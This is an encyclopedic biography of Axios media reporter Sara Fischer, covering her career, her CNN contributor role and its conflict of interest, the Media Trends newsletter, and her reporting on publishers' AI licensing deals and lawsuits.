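# Sara Fischer: Axios media reporter and author of the Media Trends newsletter

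## Education, early jobs, Axios and television

Sara Fischer is an American journalist who covers the media business for Axios, a news company in Arlington, Virginia. She joined before the site launched and writes Media Trends, its free weekly newsletter on the business of media. She covers news and entertainment companies, advertising, social platforms and media regulation. Since 2023 she has increasingly covered AI, specifically who pays for the journalism that AI companies use and how chatbots affect the audiences of news sites. She is also a media analyst for CNN, which creates a possible conflict of interest when she covers the network.

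Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz founded Axios in 2016 after leaving Politico, the Washington political news outlet, and launched the site in 2017. Its writers use a house style, Smart Brevity, that breaks stories into short items and bullet points under fixed labels such as "Why it matters". Most articles are under 300 words. The company makes most of its money from sponsored newsletters and native advertising, which is ads formatted like the site's own articles. Cox Enterprises, a private conglomerate, bought Axios in 2022 for $525 million. It holds 70%, and the founders and staff kept the rest. Fischer, whose beat includes her own employer, wrote Axios's news story about the sale on 8 August 2022.

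### Sales jobs and reporting jobs

Fischer earned a bachelor's degree from George Washington University in 2012 and a master's in 2014. Her bachelor's was in political communication and her master's in legislative affairs, according to *Sara Fischer*, a biography from the 2018 International Symposium on Online Journalism. She worked in the media for most of her time at the university.

Accounts of her internships differ. Brown (2019), in *SMPA Alumna Talks Making Her Own Luck*, a profile for the university's news site, reports that she interned at The Atlantic from her sophomore year until her senior year, when she began interning at Politico. TVmaze's *Sara Fischer*, a television credits database entry, lists National Journal, a Washington politics magazine, as the place she started out. The Org's *Sara Fischer*, from a site of company staff charts, also lists National Journal among her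 past employers. Atlantic Media owned both The Atlantic and National Journal in those years, so both versions may describe the same internship. The Atlantic is probably the safer answer because Brown spoke to Fischer.

At Politico, Fischer became a business development associate, helping to manage sales operations and clients for the advertising team. In 2013 she moved to CNN's Washington bureau, where she wrote breaking news for CNN Politics and co-wrote Gut Check, the network's political newsletter. TVmaze also lists her as a production assistant and news assistant at CNN. In 2014 she joined the New York Times team that sold political advertising. Her last job before Axios was as a digital producer at The Washington Post, where she made and edited segments for live and online audiences.

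Fischer moved from sales to news, back to sales, and back to news. News organisations traditionally keep the two apart so that advertisers can neither buy coverage nor block it. It is unusual to have worked on both sides by mid-career, and Fischer had switched three times before then. Brown says explicitly that she was not a journalist at The Atlantic, Politico or the Times. When Axios hired her, she had at most a few years of newsroom experience, from CNN and the Post, but she also knew how a news outlet sells itself to advertisers. Brown's profile calls this combination "invaluable" to her at Axios. A university can be expected to speak well of its graduates, but Poynter, a nonprofit institute that trains journalists and reports on the trade, also highlighted the combination when it reported her hiring.

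### Axios's media trends writer

Axios hired Fischer as its "media trends writer". "This is not a conventional media beat," VandeHei told Poynter by email. In his view, few things were changing as fast or with as much consequence as the way people get and share news, and her job would be to help political and business leaders, as well as serious news consumers around the country, anticipate those changes. Traditional media reporting is largely about newsrooms, including anchor appointments and disputes between editors and owners. VandeHei was describing something closer to industry analysis for people who need to make decisions, and a former ad seller is a less surprising choice for that than for a traditional media beat. Poynter added that she would also explain how the media affects other sectors, in line with Axios's stated interest in places where business, technology and politics collide.

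The Org dates her arrival at Axios to December 2016. *Sara Fischer*, a speaker biography from the advertising industry conference Advertising Week, also gives 2016 and calls her a founding staff member. Axios did not launch until 2017, so counting her tenure from the launch makes it a year too short.

Her title has since changed. She was a "media reporter" in 2018 and 2019. ISOJ's *Sara Fischer*, for the 2023 symposium, gives her title as "senior media reporter". By 2024 the biography in Advertising Week's *Sara Fischer* has "media correspondent", although the line under her name on the same page still reads "Media Reporter". A podcast host introduced her by the older senior title in January 2025. The change to "media correspondent" most likely came in 2023 or 2024, with some labels left out of date. Under either title, besides writing, she oversees Axios's media coverage and guides the company's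 related products and events.

Most of Fischer's honours are places on lists. In 2019, Forbes put her on its "30 Under 30" media list, and the magazine-industry publication Folio named her to its Folio 100. According to 4As, the trade body for American advertising agencies, Mediaite listed her among the most influential people in news media in 2022, and The Washingtonian included her in its 500 most powerful people in Washington in 2022 and 2023. An association of business journalists named Media Trends the best media and entertainment newsletter for 2025, and this award is probably more informative because it was given for the work itself.

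### Work as a television analyst and podcast guest

A media analyst is a paid commentator who explains news about the media on a television network. Networks also use the word "contributor", usually for someone whose main job is elsewhere. The work overlaps with reporting, but a reporter finds and checks information and publishes it through an editor, while an analyst answers an anchor's questions live, often about a story somebody else broke. The anchor wants a judgement along with the facts.

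A CNN transcript (2026) shows how a media analyst on television mixes facts, predictions, interpretation and opinion. On 5 June 2026 the anchor Audie Cornish asked Brian Stelter, the network's chief media analyst, about the turmoil at "60 Minutes", the CBS News programme that had just lost its correspondent Scott Pelley. Stelter said the show had three correspondents, down from seven a month earlier. He guessed that those three would probably stay, but said no one knew yet. He read a memo from the new executive producer as an attempt to stop further departures. He also gave his opinion, as a viewer, that CBS's coverage had not moved to the right. A news story would normally report the facts directly and attribute the rest to someone. Stelter works full time for CNN and Fischer mainly for Axios, but anchors ask both the same kind of question.

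Fischer often appeared on television before CNN signed her. Under a 2017 agreement, Axios reporters appeared on NBC News and MSNBC. HBO's page *Sara Fischer* lists her in the cast of the documentary series that Axios made with HBO. She was also a regular guest on "Reliable Sources", the Sunday media programme that Stelter then hosted on CNN.

CNN (2022) announced Fischer's appointment as an on-air contributor on 25 October 2022. The Org dates the role to September, so she may have started or agreed terms some weeks earlier. CNN said she would cover corporate media, technology, deals, entertainment, media regulation and consumer habits, which is roughly her Axios beat. It also said she would "report on air", so it did not sharply separate analysis from reporting.

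Arrangements like hers are common. Under Jeff Zucker, who ran the network before 2022, CNN signed David Fahrenthold and Wesley Lowery as contributors while both were reporters at The Washington Post. The technology journalist Kara Swisher got a similar role in November 2023. According to CNN (2023), she would join a weekly panel show and comment on breaking stories about technology, culture and media.

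TVmaze lists Fischer as a guest journalist on "CNN Primetime" on 11 April 2023. A month later, on 12 May, she was on "CNN This Morning" to discuss Linda Yaccarino, the NBCUniversal advertising chief, whose departure the company had announced that morning. Yaccarino looked likely to become chief executive of Twitter under its owner, Elon Musk. In an item from the trade site TheWrap that IMDb carries, Fischer said Yaccarino's main challenge would be to "convince Elon Musk not to fire her in a few weeks". Her other point was less quotable and more useful. Yaccarino knew the big accounts on Madison Avenue, the centre of the American advertising trade, but Twitter would need to court small and mid-sized businesses, which is a different kind of selling. It is the sort of thing that somebody who has worked in ad sales would notice. (Yaccarino did take the job, and kept it for two years.)

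Fischer speaks at greater length on podcasts. The Rebooting Show's *Axios' Sara Fischer on the alternative media's growth* (2025) spent 54 minutes on why established news organisations have lost influence to podcasters, YouTubers and independent creators, and how they might adapt. *Sara Fischer*, her guest page on the site of the business podcast Masters of Scale, lists an episode covering topics from the late-night host Stephen Colbert to Donald Trump's lawsuit against The Wall Street Journal. In March 2026 she discussed corporate mergers and the future of journalism on Substack, a platform for independent newsletters, on the podcast of The Poynter Report, a daily newsletter about the news business. These programmes are made for people who work in media or run companies, much the same audience VandeHei had described to Poynter.

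### Covering CNN while CNN pays her

CNN, a large company on Fischer's beat, also pays her. She might go easier on the network than she otherwise would, perhaps without noticing. Even if she never does, readers who know about the contract cannot easily tell whether a judgement in CNN's favour is fair or lenient.

Both sides addressed this briefly at the start. CNN's announcement said that Fischer would go on covering the network and its parent, then Warner Bros. Discovery. Fischer told her newsletter's readers that she would stay a full-time Axios reporter and "continue to cover CNN and its parent Warner Bros. Discovery" (quoted in Razo, 2022, *Axios' Sara Fischer Joins CNN as Media Beat Contributor*). Recusal would have meant handing every CNN story to a colleague. That would have been cleaner in principle, but it would have taken Axios's lead media reporter off one of the biggest stories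 in the business. It also might not have helped much, since Kerry Flynn, Axios's other media reporter, used to work at CNN too.

Axios chose to disclose Fischer's work for CNN. Besides the 2022 notice, her biography on the sales page for Axios' *Media Trends Executive*, the paid membership built around her newsletter, describes her as a contributor and analyst for CNN. A line in each story about CNN would also inform readers who don't read her biography.

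The most specific complaint about her treatment of CNN predates the contract. On 11 January 2022 the conservative site Townhall attacked an article she had published that morning about hiring at the three big cable news channels. Fox News had given its 7 p.m. hour to Jesse Watters, and MSNBC was bringing in Symone Sanders, who had until recently been Vice President Kamala Harris's chief spokeswoman. CNN had hired Audie Cornish from the public radio network NPR. Fischer wrote that Fox and MSNBC were "doubling down on partisan voices", while CNN appeared to be pushing into lifestyle and hard news for CNN+, its new streaming service. Townhall's *Axios Journalist Who Previously Worked for CNN* objected that she was a former CNN employee praising CNN, that her article closely followed one by Stelter the night before, and that she had once worked for Stelter's programme. It counted at least seven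 segments with her as a guest in the second half of 2021. It includes no reply from her.

The complaint is partly fair. A frequent guest on a programme who shares its host's view of the host's own network is close to her subject, and many conservatives would dispute that CNN was the unpartisan one of the three. But the contrast she drew had a basis in that week's hires, and the sentence Townhall quotes is narrower than Townhall's headline, in which she calls CNN the "hard news" alternative to its rivals. She was writing about programming for CNN+, and she hedged. Warner Bros. Discovery shut CNN+ down that April, less than a month after launch. The complaint also came nine months before CNN announced her appointment, so it cannot show how the contract affected her reporting. At most it is evidence that she was already on friendly terms with the network.

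Fischer also discussed the sale of CNN's own parent, Warner, on CNN. Netflix had agreed to buy Warner's studios and streaming business, while Paramount Skydance, which David Ellison ran and which already owned CBS, wanted the whole company, including CNN. Netflix dropped out on 26 February 2026, and Cornish interviewed Fischer on "CNN This Morning" the next day. The Daily Beast's *CNN Host Demands Answers On-Air Amid Network's MAGA Makeover* reports that Cornish asked what to make of the way the White House talked about the deal, given Trump's public comments about CNN. Fischer said the Justice Department is supposed to decide independently whether to sue to block a merger, though the attorney general, Pam Bondi, was very close to the president. She added that any suit would go to a judge, that judges had struck down deals like this before, and that foreign regulators would also have a say.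 She doubted that Netflix's visit to the White House had ended its bid, but thought it might have helped persuade the company's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, that a long, expensive public fight lay ahead.

She was blunter about CNN a few weeks later. On the podcast that Poynter (2026) describes, she said CNN was "at the bottom of the totem pole" for its prospective owner, Paramount, which cared first about regulatory approval, then about savings and opportunities from combining the companies, and especially wanted to merge the technology behind their streaming services. An analyst trying to please the network would be unlikely to say that. Still, neither appearance is a strong test of her independence, because explaining a merger or ranking a buyer's priorities carries less risk for a contributor than a damaging story about CNN's own management. None of her critics identifies a story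 that the contract distorted.

Paramount closed the deal on 6 October 2026. It paid $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt, and the merged company took the name Skydance, Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros*. In September, Griffing (2026) reported in *Kara Swisher Says She's Leaving CNN Following Ellison Merger* that Swisher, also a contributor, was leaving because she did not want to work for the new owners. Fischer appears to have stayed. Axios's undated membership page still lists her CNN role, and no news of her leaving had followed the takeover by early December 2026. If she is still under contract, the conflict has grown, because the company that pays her now owns CBS News as well as CNN, along with two film studios and the streaming services HBO Max and Paramount+.

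## How the Media Trends newsletter works

Fischer launched Media Trends in early 2017, at about the same time as the Axios site. It comes out on Tuesdays. Axios aims it at people who run digital media and marketing businesses, and its stories reflect that audience. The seven items in the 28 January 2025 edition (Axios, 2025) included a threatened defamation suit against The Daily Beast, Netflix's subscriber numbers, and a new way of counting television viewers that an industry body had just accredited. The lawsuit might interest plenty of people, but the new counting method matters mostly to those who buy or sell television advertising. Two of the seven items came from other Axios reporters, whom Fischer credited, so the newsletter is partly a digest of the company's wider coverage.

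The newsletter's stated readership has grown by roughly 60%. ISOJ in 2023 and Advertising Week in 2024 both gave it as over 100,000 professionals in media, technology and entertainment. By April 2026, when Fischer was listed as a speaker at the NAB Show, the American broadcasters' trade fair, the figure was over 160,000, which 4As also gives. These are all Axios's own figures, and the biographies that contain them are nearly identical, so they amount to one source. It is unclear from them whether "reaches" refers to subscribers or people who open the email. The growth is probably real, but it is hard to date because the 2024 number may already have been a year old.

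Fischer's biographies also describe the newsletter's award loosely. SABEW's *2024 Best in Business Awards* (2025), the business journalism association's own list of winners, has no category for media and entertainment newsletters. Fischer won the category for newsletters on any business subject, in the division for medium-sized entrants, with an entry called "2024: The Media Campaign". She did not win the category for media and entertainment stories. The award she won is arguably better than one for media newsletters alone, since she also competed against newsletters on other business subjects.

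### One issue, item by item

The 22 September 2026 issue of *Axios Media Trends* (Fischer, 2026) is a good example of the newsletter's format. It opens by giving its length as 1,986 words, or seven and a half minutes of reading. It then names its two editors and advertises Fischer's October conference before the lead item, which runs under the standing heading "1 big thing". Issues vary in length. The one sent on 25 February 2025 had 2,547 words (Axios, 2025), and the one sent on 31 March 2026 had 1,778 (Axios, 2026). The reading times assume about 270 words a minute, which is fairly fast for text full of numbers.

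That September's lead item was about falling traffic to news sites. After a one-sentence summary, bold labels introduce nearly every paragraph. "Why it matters" introduces the consequence, "Zoom in" the main numbers, "Context" the history, and "Between the lines" what publishers are doing about it. Near the end, "Yes, but" introduces a less gloomy reading from an executive at Chartbeat, which supplied some of the data. A hurried reader can stop after the second labeled paragraph and still have the story. A link at the bottom leads to a longer version, which in this case is for paying members.

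The labels are a less reliable guide to how certain a claim is. For example, Fischer's "Reality check" on why people scroll less than they used to is a plausible guess, though a reader would expect a hard fact under that label.

This matters more in the second item, on Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. A group of states, led by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued to block the deal on antitrust grounds and had just settled. Fischer argues that David Ellison won by finding Bonta's weak spot. Ellison threatened to move the company and thousands of jobs out of California, and prominent Democrats in the state then pressed Bonta to settle.

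Anyone could check some of the reported facts, such as the terms of the settlement, which did not force Paramount to sell anything. Other parts rely on sources, whom Fischer identifies as far as she can. An unnamed person familiar with the talks told her that Governor Gavin Newsom had played a key role in arranging them. Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner whom she describes as a vocal critic of the deal, theorized that the other states could not afford to keep fighting without California.

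Then, under "My thought bubble", she gives her own view. Ellison had said in August that he believed the suit was really about his stewardship of CNN. Bonta had always presented it as an ordinary antitrust case, but after the settlement Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said his state had wanted Paramount to give up both CNN and CBS News. In Fischer's view, Tong's statement confirmed Ellison's suspicions.

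The "My thought bubble" label is useful, though the judgement under it is debatable, since Tong spoke for one state and not the one leading the case. Fischer also gives opinions elsewhere in the item. Under "Why it matters" she calls the settlement "a massive win for Paramount", and under "The bottom line" she writes that Ellison "played his hand brilliantly". Readers who assumed that only the text under "My thought bubble" was opinion would mistake both remarks for reporting. Both are defensible, given how little Paramount had to concede. But Fischer does not mention in the item that she is paid by CNN, which was part of what Ellison was buying.

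### Filings, platform rules and readers

In January 2025, Fischer told Brian Morrissey, the host of The Rebooting Show, that she writes for people like her younger self, an ad seller who needed to know things quickly to do her job. She thinks much of the news industry has been writing for itself and for prizes. She says she aims for a "first-grade reading level". That is an exaggeration, since she uses terms like "behavioral remedy", but her sentences are short and her readers use most of the jargon at work.

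Fischer argues that reporters will break stories if they spend hours reading the long reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. She says the same of the rules that big platforms set for content and advertising, which she is happy to use bots to sift. She recalled going through a mass of advertising data and finding something nobody else had, which became "a huge scoop", though she did not say what it was.

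Fischer's other source is her readers. In *Sara Fischer, AXIOS media reporter, calls in from DC*, an early episode of the advertising podcast ADLANDIA, she recommends that journalists focus on five key things, talk to everyone and trust their gut. The episode notes give her email address and invite listeners to write to her. In March 2026 she was still asking readers to email her, to arrange meetings around a conference in Miami. She told Morrissey that journalists used to see audience-building as a sign that someone wasn't committed to the craft. She thinks this was a mistake, because reporters who know their community learn from it and get scoops.

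Most good trade reporters would agree with this approach, but it gives a reporter reasons to stay on good terms with the executives she covers. Those executives read Media Trends, appear in it and give Fischer tips, and some now pay for the premium version. The filings are a partial safeguard because she can read them without the executives' goodwill.

### Counting the candidates' interviews

Fischer's count of media appearances in the 2024 presidential campaign took similar patience. By late October, the usual account was that Donald Trump and Kamala Harris had passed over the traditional press for podcasts. Fortune (2024) listed NPR, The New York Times, PBS and The Washington Post among the outlets that had tried and failed to interview them, while Harris went on "Call Her Daddy" and Trump on "Bussin' With the Boys". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), a column headlined "The big media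 era is over", said the mainstream media's dominance in presidential elections had "shattered". Fischer supplied examples of Harris's appearances on niche programmes for that column.

She then charted every media appearance by both sides from August to November. Traditional outlets had the most "by far", she told Morrissey. Trump was on Fox almost daily, Harris did a lot of conventional radio, and each did only a few podcasts. Axios (2026) later told its paying members that the vast majority of the two candidates' appearances were with mainstream outlets.

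However, a count of appearances does not measure audience size. Trump's three-hour conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan counts as one appearance, the same as ten minutes on Fox, but it drew 33 million views in a weekend. According to the Axios column, it reached far more potential male voters than a dozen or more cable news interviews would have.

The result also depends on what counts as traditional media. Axios' *The Harris-Walz media strategy* (September 2024) tallied the campaigns' dealings with the press but left out interviews with partisan commentators. That excluded more than 25 interviews that Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, had given on Fox News, Newsmax and elsewhere, along with several podcasts, and left Trump with two national television interviews. Fischer evidently treats Fox as traditional media. This is reasonable for a big cable network founded in 1996, but grouping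 its opinion hosts with the podcasters would change the result for Trump.

Fischer's count is evidence that the candidates had not given up on traditional outlets. She still agreed with Morrissey that the election was a wake-up call, and she thought most Americans were now getting at least as much of their news from alternative sources as from traditional ones.

### Media Trends Executive

Axios began selling Media Trends Executive on 28 January 2025. It was the company's third paid membership of this kind, according to MediaPost's *Axios To Offer Media Trends Membership Subscriptions*. Fischer writes it with Kerry Flynn, who covers advertising and the creator economy and previously worked at the trade site Digiday. Members get exclusive stories, quick analysis of breaking news and a monthly newsletter that covers one subject per issue, such as copyright and AI. They also get webinars, networking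 events and an annual trends report.

The quarterly reports are probably the newsletter's most distinctive part. One series compares changes in content moderation and advertising rules across the major social media, search and AI platforms, and another covers the advertising economy. Fischer told Morrissey that Hollywood already had plenty of coverage and that the advertising trade press spent much of its time on agency moves. She saw room for a more practical resource on what platforms were changing and where the money was going, which she had wanted when she sold ads.

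Shortly before the launch, Fischer expected the membership to cost "300 or 400 bucks" a year. Axios charges $395 a year, or about $420 for members who pay quarterly ($105) or monthly ($34.95). Only annual members get the annual report, and monthly members do not get the quarterly reports either. On the ticket page for the 2026 conference, Axios values a year's membership at $495, so either the price has changed or the page overstates the value. Fischer said the weekly newsletter would stay free "for now".

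That conference, Media Trends Live, cost $750 for general admission. Fischer and Flynn hosted it on 20 October 2026, and the main guests on the programme included Emma Tucker, the editor of The Wall Street Journal, and Mark Lazarus, the chief executive of the cable company Versant (Axios, 2026). For the first conference, in 2025, Axios announced the publisher Dotdash Meredith as sponsor in the same month that Fischer reported on its layoffs. Trade publications often do business this way, and there is no sign that the sponsorship softened her coverage. But Axios does earn money from the companies she covers, partly by using her name.

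Axios thinks it should build products around reporters like Fischer. VandeHei has talked about elevating "stars", and Morrissey's notes to the episode link this to AI, which now writes in the Smart Brevity style by default. If any chatbot can write short bullet points, the format is worth less without somebody who has news to put in it. In *Axios ahead*, VandeHei (2026) predicted that general news would wither because AI would satisfy passive consumers, while serious readers and businesses would want more than a machine could give them. He argued that only reporters can get people to share or leak information. He announced products organised by job title, starting with senior executives, and Media Trends Executive looks like an early version of the idea. VandeHei is selling these products, and he concedes that parts of the argument rest on Axios's own assumptions.

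Fischer's own, more modest explanation is that media people follow her much as foreign-policy people follow her colleague Barak Ravid, and that Axios tries to match each reporter to the right audience. She also sees why some journalists build a following inside a big institution, then go independent once they are confident that it will come with them. They can change platforms much faster than a company with departments and union contracts. She thought the media reporter Oliver Darcy was doing very well with his subscription newsletter. Before leaving Axios herself, she would have to weigh the loss of newsroom lawyers, colleagues' sources and "Mike Allen's brain". A brand built on one person can also disappear when that person retires or dies. A membership inside Axios avoids some of these problems, and having Flynn as co-author makes it a little less dependent on Fischer.

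### Curiosity and trust

Fischer thinks news organisations lost trust partly because of how they presented the news. When they depended on clicks from Facebook, she told Morrissey, they became "addicted to the hot take", typically an opinion that the reporter then looks for facts to support. She wants journalists to be more curious, and to stick to the facts but deliver them with "deep respect for all perspectives". When she covers the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, she can see why a Democratic commissioner wants one thing and a Republican another, so she often finds it hard to have personal politics. She also complains that reporters neglect partisan companies because they are partisan. She had reported that The Daily Wire, a conservative media company, was worth well over $1 billion, which investors need to know whatever they think of its politics.

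Morrissey himself noted that Rogan's apparent curiosity, a large part of his appeal, sometimes turns into "just asking questions" about things like whether the moon landing happened. Fischer's insistence on facts addresses this problem, at least in principle, because a reporter can be curious about why people doubt the moon landing without doubting that it happened.

In the same conversation, Fischer said that trust is now so low that people disbelieve even true reports, and that reporters at The New York Times, whose journalism she calls "gold standard", have a harder time getting Republicans to talk to them because of the paper's demonisation in the Trump era. If she is right, much of the distrust comes from politics, and a more curious Times would not necessarily win those people back. The evidence for curiosity was also weak, because Morrissey had taken the idea from one man's answer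 in a focus group of about 12. Curiosity probably does work for Fischer's own readers, who need accurate information about companies they may dislike. But they stand to lose money if they are misinformed, which gives them a stronger reason than most news audiences have to believe an unwelcome report.

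## Reporting on AI licensing deals since 2023

Since 2023, many of the companies Fischer covers have either licensed their journalism to AI developers or sued them for using it without permission. In a licensing deal, a publisher lets an AI developer use its articles in return for money, technology or both. The developer often promises to name the publisher in its chatbot's answers and link to the articles. The deal also gives the developer some protection against a copyright suit.

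Publishers license articles to AI companies for two uses. The first is training, in which the company runs huge amounts of text through a model, which adjusts its internal settings to get better at predicting what comes next. The model keeps patterns from the articles, and occasionally whole passages, but no link to their sources. The second is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up articles relevant to a chatbot user's question and passes them to the model, which writes its answer from them. The chatbot can then cite its sources, and the company can count how often it uses each publisher's work, though there is no such simple count for training.

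In May 2024, The Atlantic and Vox Media, which owned The Verge and New York Magazine, each signed a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI could both train on their archives and use their current articles to answer questions, with citations and links. Both publishers got OpenAI's technology for their own products. Neither disclosed a price, though Axios thought it "safe to assume" that OpenAI was paying.

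### The Associated Press and a grant for local news

On 13 July 2023, Fischer reported that the Associated Press (AP) had made a deal with OpenAI. Nieman Lab (2023) and the First Amendment Coalition's *The state of journalism* both credit the story to her. According to The Daily Wire's *AP Strikes Deal With OpenAI For News Sharing And Tech Expertise*, which drew on the Axios story, the two-year deal would give OpenAI some of AP's text archive back to 1985. In return, AP would get to use OpenAI's technology and receive its help developing products.

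The two organisations did not disclose the price. They also did not specify how AP might use generative AI, which it was not using in its news stories at the time.

Fischer called the deal "one of the first official news-sharing agreements" between a major American news company and an AI firm. ChatGPT was less than eight months old, so there had been little time for other agreements. The word "official" matters because publishers would soon allege in court that OpenAI had already used their articles without permission.

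AP and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day, so the story was not an exclusive. AP also ran its own report, which Fortune published as *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). In it, Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, gave a good reason for OpenAI to pay. Courts might later rule against training on unlicensed articles, and a contract guarantees access whatever they decide.

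Five days later, OpenAI announced a grant to the American Journalism Project (AJP), a nonprofit that funds local news outlets. OpenAI committed $5 million over two years, plus up to $5 million in credits for its products, according to Axios' *OpenAI strikes $5 million-plus local news deal*. AJP would pass money to ten of its 41 outlets for experiments with AI and set up a small studio to help them. The reported terms gave OpenAI no articles, so the grant was not a licence, but the studio would tell OpenAI what worked and what didn't. Sarabeth Berman, AJP's chief executive, said it was "totally a possibility" that AI companies would one day stop funding news, as Meta had. Other outlets also covered the announcement, including the Columbia Journalism Review in *AI, the media, and the lessons of the past* (2023).

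OpenAI renewed the grant in July 2026 for another two years. The cash stayed at $5 million, but the credits fell to $3 million. By then AJP had used the original money to fund 31 outlets. Axios published *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* as an exclusive, with interviews from both organisations. Tom Rubin, who handles intellectual property and content for OpenAI, told Axios that the company saw its local news deals as part of its mission and not as a commercial necessity. That may be sincere, but newspapers are suing OpenAI, so it also has a commercial reason to be seen helping them.

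Fischer is not the only Axios reporter who covers these deals, so the company's coverage of them is not all hers.

### Lawsuits, and a scoop about Meta

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, in December 2023. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital also sued the two companies on 30 April 2024. Their main complaint, according to Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024), was that the companies had trained models on millions of their articles without permission or payment. They also objected to the chatbots' answers, including false claims about the newspapers that a training licence would not fix. For example, ChatGPT falsely claimed that The Denver Post had published research showing that smoking could cure asthma.

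Axios argued that publishers who had accepted millions of dollars a year in licensing deals were undermining the Times, which wanted billions in damages. The deals could plausibly reduce the size of an award, but they also show that there is a market for the articles, which helps a publisher argue that copying them for free did it harm.

Publishers had practical reasons to sign anyway. A deal might bring in as much as a settlement, and much sooner, when Axios was already warning that AI tools could wipe out much of the traffic publishers got from search. Companies that sued might eventually win more, but they would have to wait. News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed with OpenAI in May 2024 even though it held copyright registrations that could have supported a suit like the Times's.

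Fischer's clearest scoop on AI licensing came on 25 October 2024, when she reported that Meta had made a multi-year deal with Reuters, Meta's first news deal of the AI era. Roush, in *Reuters strikes AI deal with Facebook*, names her as the reporter, and TheWrap's *Meta Strikes AI Deal With Reuters* says Axios was first with the news. From that day, Meta's chatbot would use Reuters stories to answer American users' questions about current events, with citations and links. A source told her that Meta would pay Reuters but did not say how much.

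In Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Fischer also wrote that it was unclear whether Meta could train its Llama model on the articles. She had asked Meta for comment, but its statement covered only answers to users, and Reuters did not comment. The point was useful because many readers would have assumed that an "AI deal" included training. She also noted that Meta had paid publishers tens of millions of dollars for a news section in 2019 and later cut the funding.

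Axios labels some of these stories "Scoop" and others "Exclusive." The Meta story relied on people familiar with an agreement that neither company had announced. For the AJP renewal, executives from both sides talked to Axios, and they had reason to want the coverage. Such an exclusive is still news, but it is better evidence of a reporter's access than of her investigative work.

### From lump sums to payment per use

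Most early deals paid publishers a fixed amount. The publisher gets predictable income, and the AI company takes the risk that few users will ask about the news. But the publisher earns nothing extra if its articles are popular, and it has to negotiate again when the contract ends. Small publishers may never get an offer. Payment per use could include them, but their income would then depend on what people ask chatbots, and they would have to trust whoever counts the uses.

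In September 2025, Fischer and Kerry Flynn reported that Microsoft was talking to American publishers about a marketplace that would pay them when AI products used their content. Both bylines appear in TipRanks' *Microsoft in talks to build AI marketplace for publishers, Axios reports*. Their sources were publishing executives who had heard about the plan from Microsoft. Fischer and Flynn reported that the marketplace would start as a pilot with a limited number of publishers. Microsoft would be the first big technology company to build one.

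Fischer wrote in her newsletter that Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, would be the first buyer. She described a slide Microsoft had shown at a private event in Monaco, which read, "You deserve to be paid on the quality of your IP." She thought the industry was desperate for a big technology company to build a marketplace, because startups such as TollBit and ProRata.ai had begun building them but did not have enough inventory.

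By April 2026, seven months after Fischer and Flynn's report, Microsoft had signed up more publishers, but the marketplace's future still depended on finding more buyers, and Microsoft was still talking to other AI companies about buying through it. Microsoft planned to charge a technology fee rather than take a cut of each sale, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026). Deals to use publishers' content in AI answers still typically involved upfront payments, the same story noted.

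Some companies have gone ahead without a marketplace of that size. Fischer's newsletter reported that Dow Jones, The Wall Street Journal's parent company, had started paying publishers when business customers of its Factiva database used their articles in AI summaries. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that Reach, the British publisher of the Mirror and the Express, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon in 2026. Publishers still sign large fixed deals too. Tobitt lists one between News Corp and Meta worth up to $50 million a year, and counts around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

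### Axios's own agreement with OpenAI

On 15 January 2025, Axios became one of the publishers that OpenAI pays. Under a three-year agreement, OpenAI would fund new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama. ChatGPT's answers would include attributed summaries, quotations and links from Axios stories, and Axios could build products with OpenAI's technology. Axios reported that this was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms as part of a publisher deal, although Google had done something similar with the newspaper company McClatchy in 2019.

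Neither that story, Axios's first report on its own deal, nor OpenAI's announcement (2025) mentioned training, a question Fischer had raised about Meta and Reuters three months earlier. Lapowsky reports in CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) that OpenAI may train its models on Axios's free published coverage. Staff had asked about this early on.

The arrangement has since grown to 13 local newsletters. The companies have not disclosed how much OpenAI is paying, an amount VandeHei called "significant", or whether Axios gave up its right to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* argues that the second omission matters more. This seems correct, because if Axios did give up that right, part of OpenAI's money bought protection from a lawsuit.

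In 2024, VandeHei complained about the "welfare-state mentality" of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money, but added that he would happily take a cheque for the use of Axios's work. When Axios accepted OpenAI's money, he said in Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) that the deal was an addition to Axios's local business, that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI", and that Axios would keep the four newsrooms open even if the funding stopped. He has since told CJR that the deal was a financial transaction at a fair price, and that a young company that gives away most of its stories was badly placed to lead a fight over compensation.

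His best argument is about costs. Local papers spent heavily on buildings and printing, and he thinks AI can take over nearly everything except the reporting. Robert Sanchez, who covers two Colorado counties for Axios by himself, used ChatGPT to draft a public records request and check what came back. Three files were missing, and he got them by the end of the day.

In January 2025, VandeHei said a local newsroom took about three years to reach or approach profitability, the same length as the OpenAI contract. In August 2026, when Axios Local as a whole was still losing money, he said it would be "a great success" if each city made a profit within five years. A newsroom that took five years would need about two more years of support from Axios after OpenAI's money ended.

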